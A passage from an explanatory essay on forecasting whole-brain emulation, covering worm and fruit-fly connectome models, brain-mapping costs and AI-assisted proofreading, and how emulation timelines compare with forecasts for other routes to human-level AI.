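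This defence works less well for neuroscience. A forecaster would look at similar projects to estimate how long scan interpretation will take, but Sandberg points out that nobody can tell which projects are similar until researchers understand the problem well. By then the comparison is too late to be useful. The interpretation time determines the date in 35 to 51 percent of the runs that use an S-shaped curve, and any real speed-up in hardware would increase that share. Sandberg suggests splitting scan interpretation into smaller problems, which might reduce the uncertainty.

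## Turning scans into working brain models, and whether other AI comes first

Sandberg could only guess how long researchers would need to learn to interpret brain scans. The worm *C. elegans* offers some evidence that interpreting them isn't easy. Biologists have had a wiring map of its roughly 300 neurons since 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a model that small, but nobody has emulated the worm.

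### What a wiring map leaves out

The 1986 map records about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles. It shows which cells connect and at how many points, but not how strongly a signal crosses each connection, how each cell responds to its inputs, or how any of this changes when the worm learns. The worm's genome also encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, molecules that can carry signals between cells that share no synapse.

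*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also signal outside synapses. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections.

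OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but its neurons send signals to the body and get none back. In BAAIWorm (2024), signals travel both ways, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical that attracts it. BAAIWorm models 136 neurons in fine detail. Its builders checked five of them against electrical recordings and adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled that of real worms. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes the worm model as covering one kind of behaviour, not the whole nervous system.

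Nobody has yet made a well-funded attempt to emulate the worm, which would test the roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the early worm projects lacked the instruments to measure what they needed. Even now, the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, blames the worm's movement. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) explains that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second while its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow.

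The worm's history therefore suggests that a wiring map is only a small part of the work, but it is much weaker evidence that emulation is impossible.

### How far wiring alone gets a fruit fly

Researchers have mapped the whole brain of the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used one such map to build the best-known fly model, with about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. (Philip Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report.) Each model neuron adds its incoming signals to a running total that gradually decays, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. A connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant for the whole brain. Whether the connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron depends on the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases.

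That constant was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 signals per second drove a motor neuron for the fly's mouthparts to about 80 percent of its maximum. They then activated other taste neurons, and touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent agreed. One new prediction was that a little-understood class of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

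This is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the tests mostly covered feeding and grooming. The model has no gap junctions, learning or body. It also leaves out the shapes of neurons and most effects of neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Its neurons fire only when stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active.

In 2026, two groups also added the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons with the settings from Shiu's model. They wrote down the criteria for success before testing 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven passed.

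Some of the failures had identifiable causes. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the motor neuron for the jump, because in a living fly the two also communicate through gap junctions, electrical links that the map lacks. The pathway worked when the team added one by hand. Smell was harder to fix. Any odour activated 68 percent of the cells in a region that stores memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. To get a realistic response, the team had to reduce the output of one class of neuron to 15 percent of the level predicted from synapse counts.

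Minnick and colleagues also put the network in a simulated body, where it reached 95 percent of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. A version with scrambled wiring reached 18 percent. But Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *The cyborg fly* and found that a hand-written rule did the navigating. The network contributed a single number for how attractive the smell was. Scrambling the wiring would spoil that number, so the comparison doesn't show that the wiring can steer a fly.

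Muñoz Arias ran maps of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies. Both simulated flies extended their mouthparts towards sugar and resisted when something pushed a leg. Neither could stand, walk on six legs or fly stably without an engineered controller.

Some failures came from missing gap junctions and wrong synapse strengths. Researchers can measure both, so these failures fit the view that emulation mostly requires long, routine work. The failure to walk is less encouraging because it isn't yet clear which missing detail is responsible.

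### Larger brains and the price of a map

The 2025 report allows a comparison of how much of each nervous system researchers had mapped and recorded:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | whole nervous system | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | 70,000 to 80,000, about once a second |
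| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain and nerve cord | most of the brain, but often without separating individual cells |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million, twice a second |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | hundreds at most |

The zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can watch activity across most of its brain. One collaboration recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva for two hours and then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the finished wiring map in 2026. The map would let modellers compare the structure and activity of almost a whole brain in one animal. A model trained on the recordings alone can predict activity a short time ahead, but training it on two other fish first did not improve its predictions.

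Mapping is still the obvious obstacle to emulating a mouse brain. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. To map a mouse brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron, and to map a human brain for the same amount, it would have to fall to about one cent.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, with the work taking up to 17 years. Proofreaders correct the mistakes software makes when it traces a neuron through millions of images, such as splitting one cell into pieces or joining two together. A single mouse neuron can take them 40 hours or more.

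Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI system trained on human-checked neurons to recognize what a real neuron looks like. According to Schons, it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that held for the entire mouse brain, the cost of proofreading would fall to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Schons now thinks newer methods could produce a map of the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. One swells the tissue so that its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and another labels neurons with different combinations of proteins.

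This is the best evidence for the grind view. The task was well defined, people could check the results, and the cost fell sharply. It fell faster than someone extrapolating from the price of human labour would have expected, because AI took over much of the work.

### Whether data or understanding is the bottleneck

Sandberg and Bostrom expected interpreting scans to be a tighter bottleneck than collecting data. Zanichelli and colleagues instead find that models are "severely data-constrained". They cite Simeon and colleagues (2024), who trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

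Computing power was often the last requirement to be met in Sandberg's 2014 model. It is now less of a worry, at least if simple model neurons are good enough. Schons estimates that a human brain simulated with them would need about 20,000 of today's graphics processors, and that moving data between memory and processors would limit its speed more than arithmetic would.

The two views of the bottleneck overlap, because much of the missing data is needed to interpret scans. Modellers need to know how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and the most direct way to learn this is to measure all three in the same animal. This is feasible in a fish larva, but no foreseeable technology can record every neuron in a mouse, so modellers will have to infer most of a mouse's neural activity from dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this inference as an unsolved problem,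 and Schons calls it speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

Collecting data from fish and flies may only take steady work, but nobody knows whether the data will yield rules that work for mammals. Armstrong and Sotala's argument holds only if it does.

Predictions about this step call for caution. In 2009, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told the TEDGlobal conference that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. Ten years later, nothing close to one existed. A major Blue Brain model published in 2024 has 4.2 million neurons from rat cortex, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain.

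Blue Brain had no wiring map. Its software generated neurons, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a brain is realistically connected only in a statistical sense. Matching the activity of living tissue does not show that the model is correct either, because different combinations of settings can produce the same activity.

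In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. The simulation ran at about 1/120 of natural speed, and the team extrapolated the network's wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. The simulation shows that computers can handle a network of that size, but it isn't an emulation of anyone's brain.

### The earlier of two dates

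Suppose researchers do solve these problems. Emulation would then be one way to reach human-level AI, but another route could get there sooner. The date of the first human-level AI is the earlier of the two:

T(AI) = min(T(emulation), T(other routes))

If emulation works and the forecast for it is right, the forecast therefore gives only the latest date by which human-level AI should arrive. If the forecast gives probabilities, human-level AI by a given year is at least as likely as emulation by then.

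The emulation forecast matters less if other routes to human-level AI are likely to succeed early. In the main version of Sandberg's model, the chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40 percent once the failed runs are included. If other routes had an independent 50 percent chance of succeeding by then, the chance of human-level AI would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. If they had a 90 percent chance, the total would be 94 percent, and emulation would add only four points.

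Sandberg and Bostrom had already warned that other kinds of AI might arrive before emulation. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that emulation would depend mostly on scaling up existing technologies, so its arrival might be easier to predict than that of other kinds of AI. They may well be right about this, but another kind of AI could still arrive first.

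Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized a related kind of forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI. Yudkowsky argued that AI would not use computing the way a brain does, so the brain's requirements could not be used to predict when AI will arrive. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

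Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered that he found Cotra's framework most useful for setting rough bounds on the date, not for picking a year. The blogger Scott Alexander thought the comparison was at least a little informative if engineers usually come within a few orders of magnitude of nature's efficiency and computing power drives progress in AI.

Yudkowsky's objection applies when someone uses the emulation date as an estimate for AI in general. It doesn't undermine estimates for emulation itself, because an emulation is supposed to work the way a brain does. Karnofsky's defence supports the same conclusion, since an emulation forecast can provide only a bound.

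### Emulation and AI forecasts in 2026

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or fish larva could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, the optimistic estimate is a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human cost estimate assumes prices will keep falling. At current prices, Schons estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion. The human date could also slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

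The first human emulation would probably combine data from many people, so it would not reproduce any one person's memories, though it could still count as human-level AI.

Forecasts for other AI are now much earlier. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that every author expects AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

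These forecasts may be too early, but even if they are off by 15 years, AI would still arrive before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. AI forecasters also get the feedback Armstrong valued most, because new AI systems appear every few months and can quickly prove them wrong, while emulation forecasters may wait years for a comparable test.

If advanced AI comes first, it could bring emulation forward. Sandberg's 2014 model leaves this out, although PATHFINDER is already an example. In the earlier example, the computer is ready in 2052 and interpretation in 2058. If human-level AI arrives in 2035 and makes the remaining research go five times as fast, interpretation is finished in about 2040, 18 years early, but emulation still has to wait for the computer until 2052. To bring emulation forward further, AI would also have to make computing cheaper or find a less demanding way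 to model the brain.

A fivefold speed-up may be too high an estimate for the laboratory work. Schons doubts that AI will accelerate the whole process, because its dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue. Chemicals need time to soak into tissue, and cultured neurons take months to mature. Scanning also destroys the brain, so researchers would want to succeed with a mouse before trying a person.
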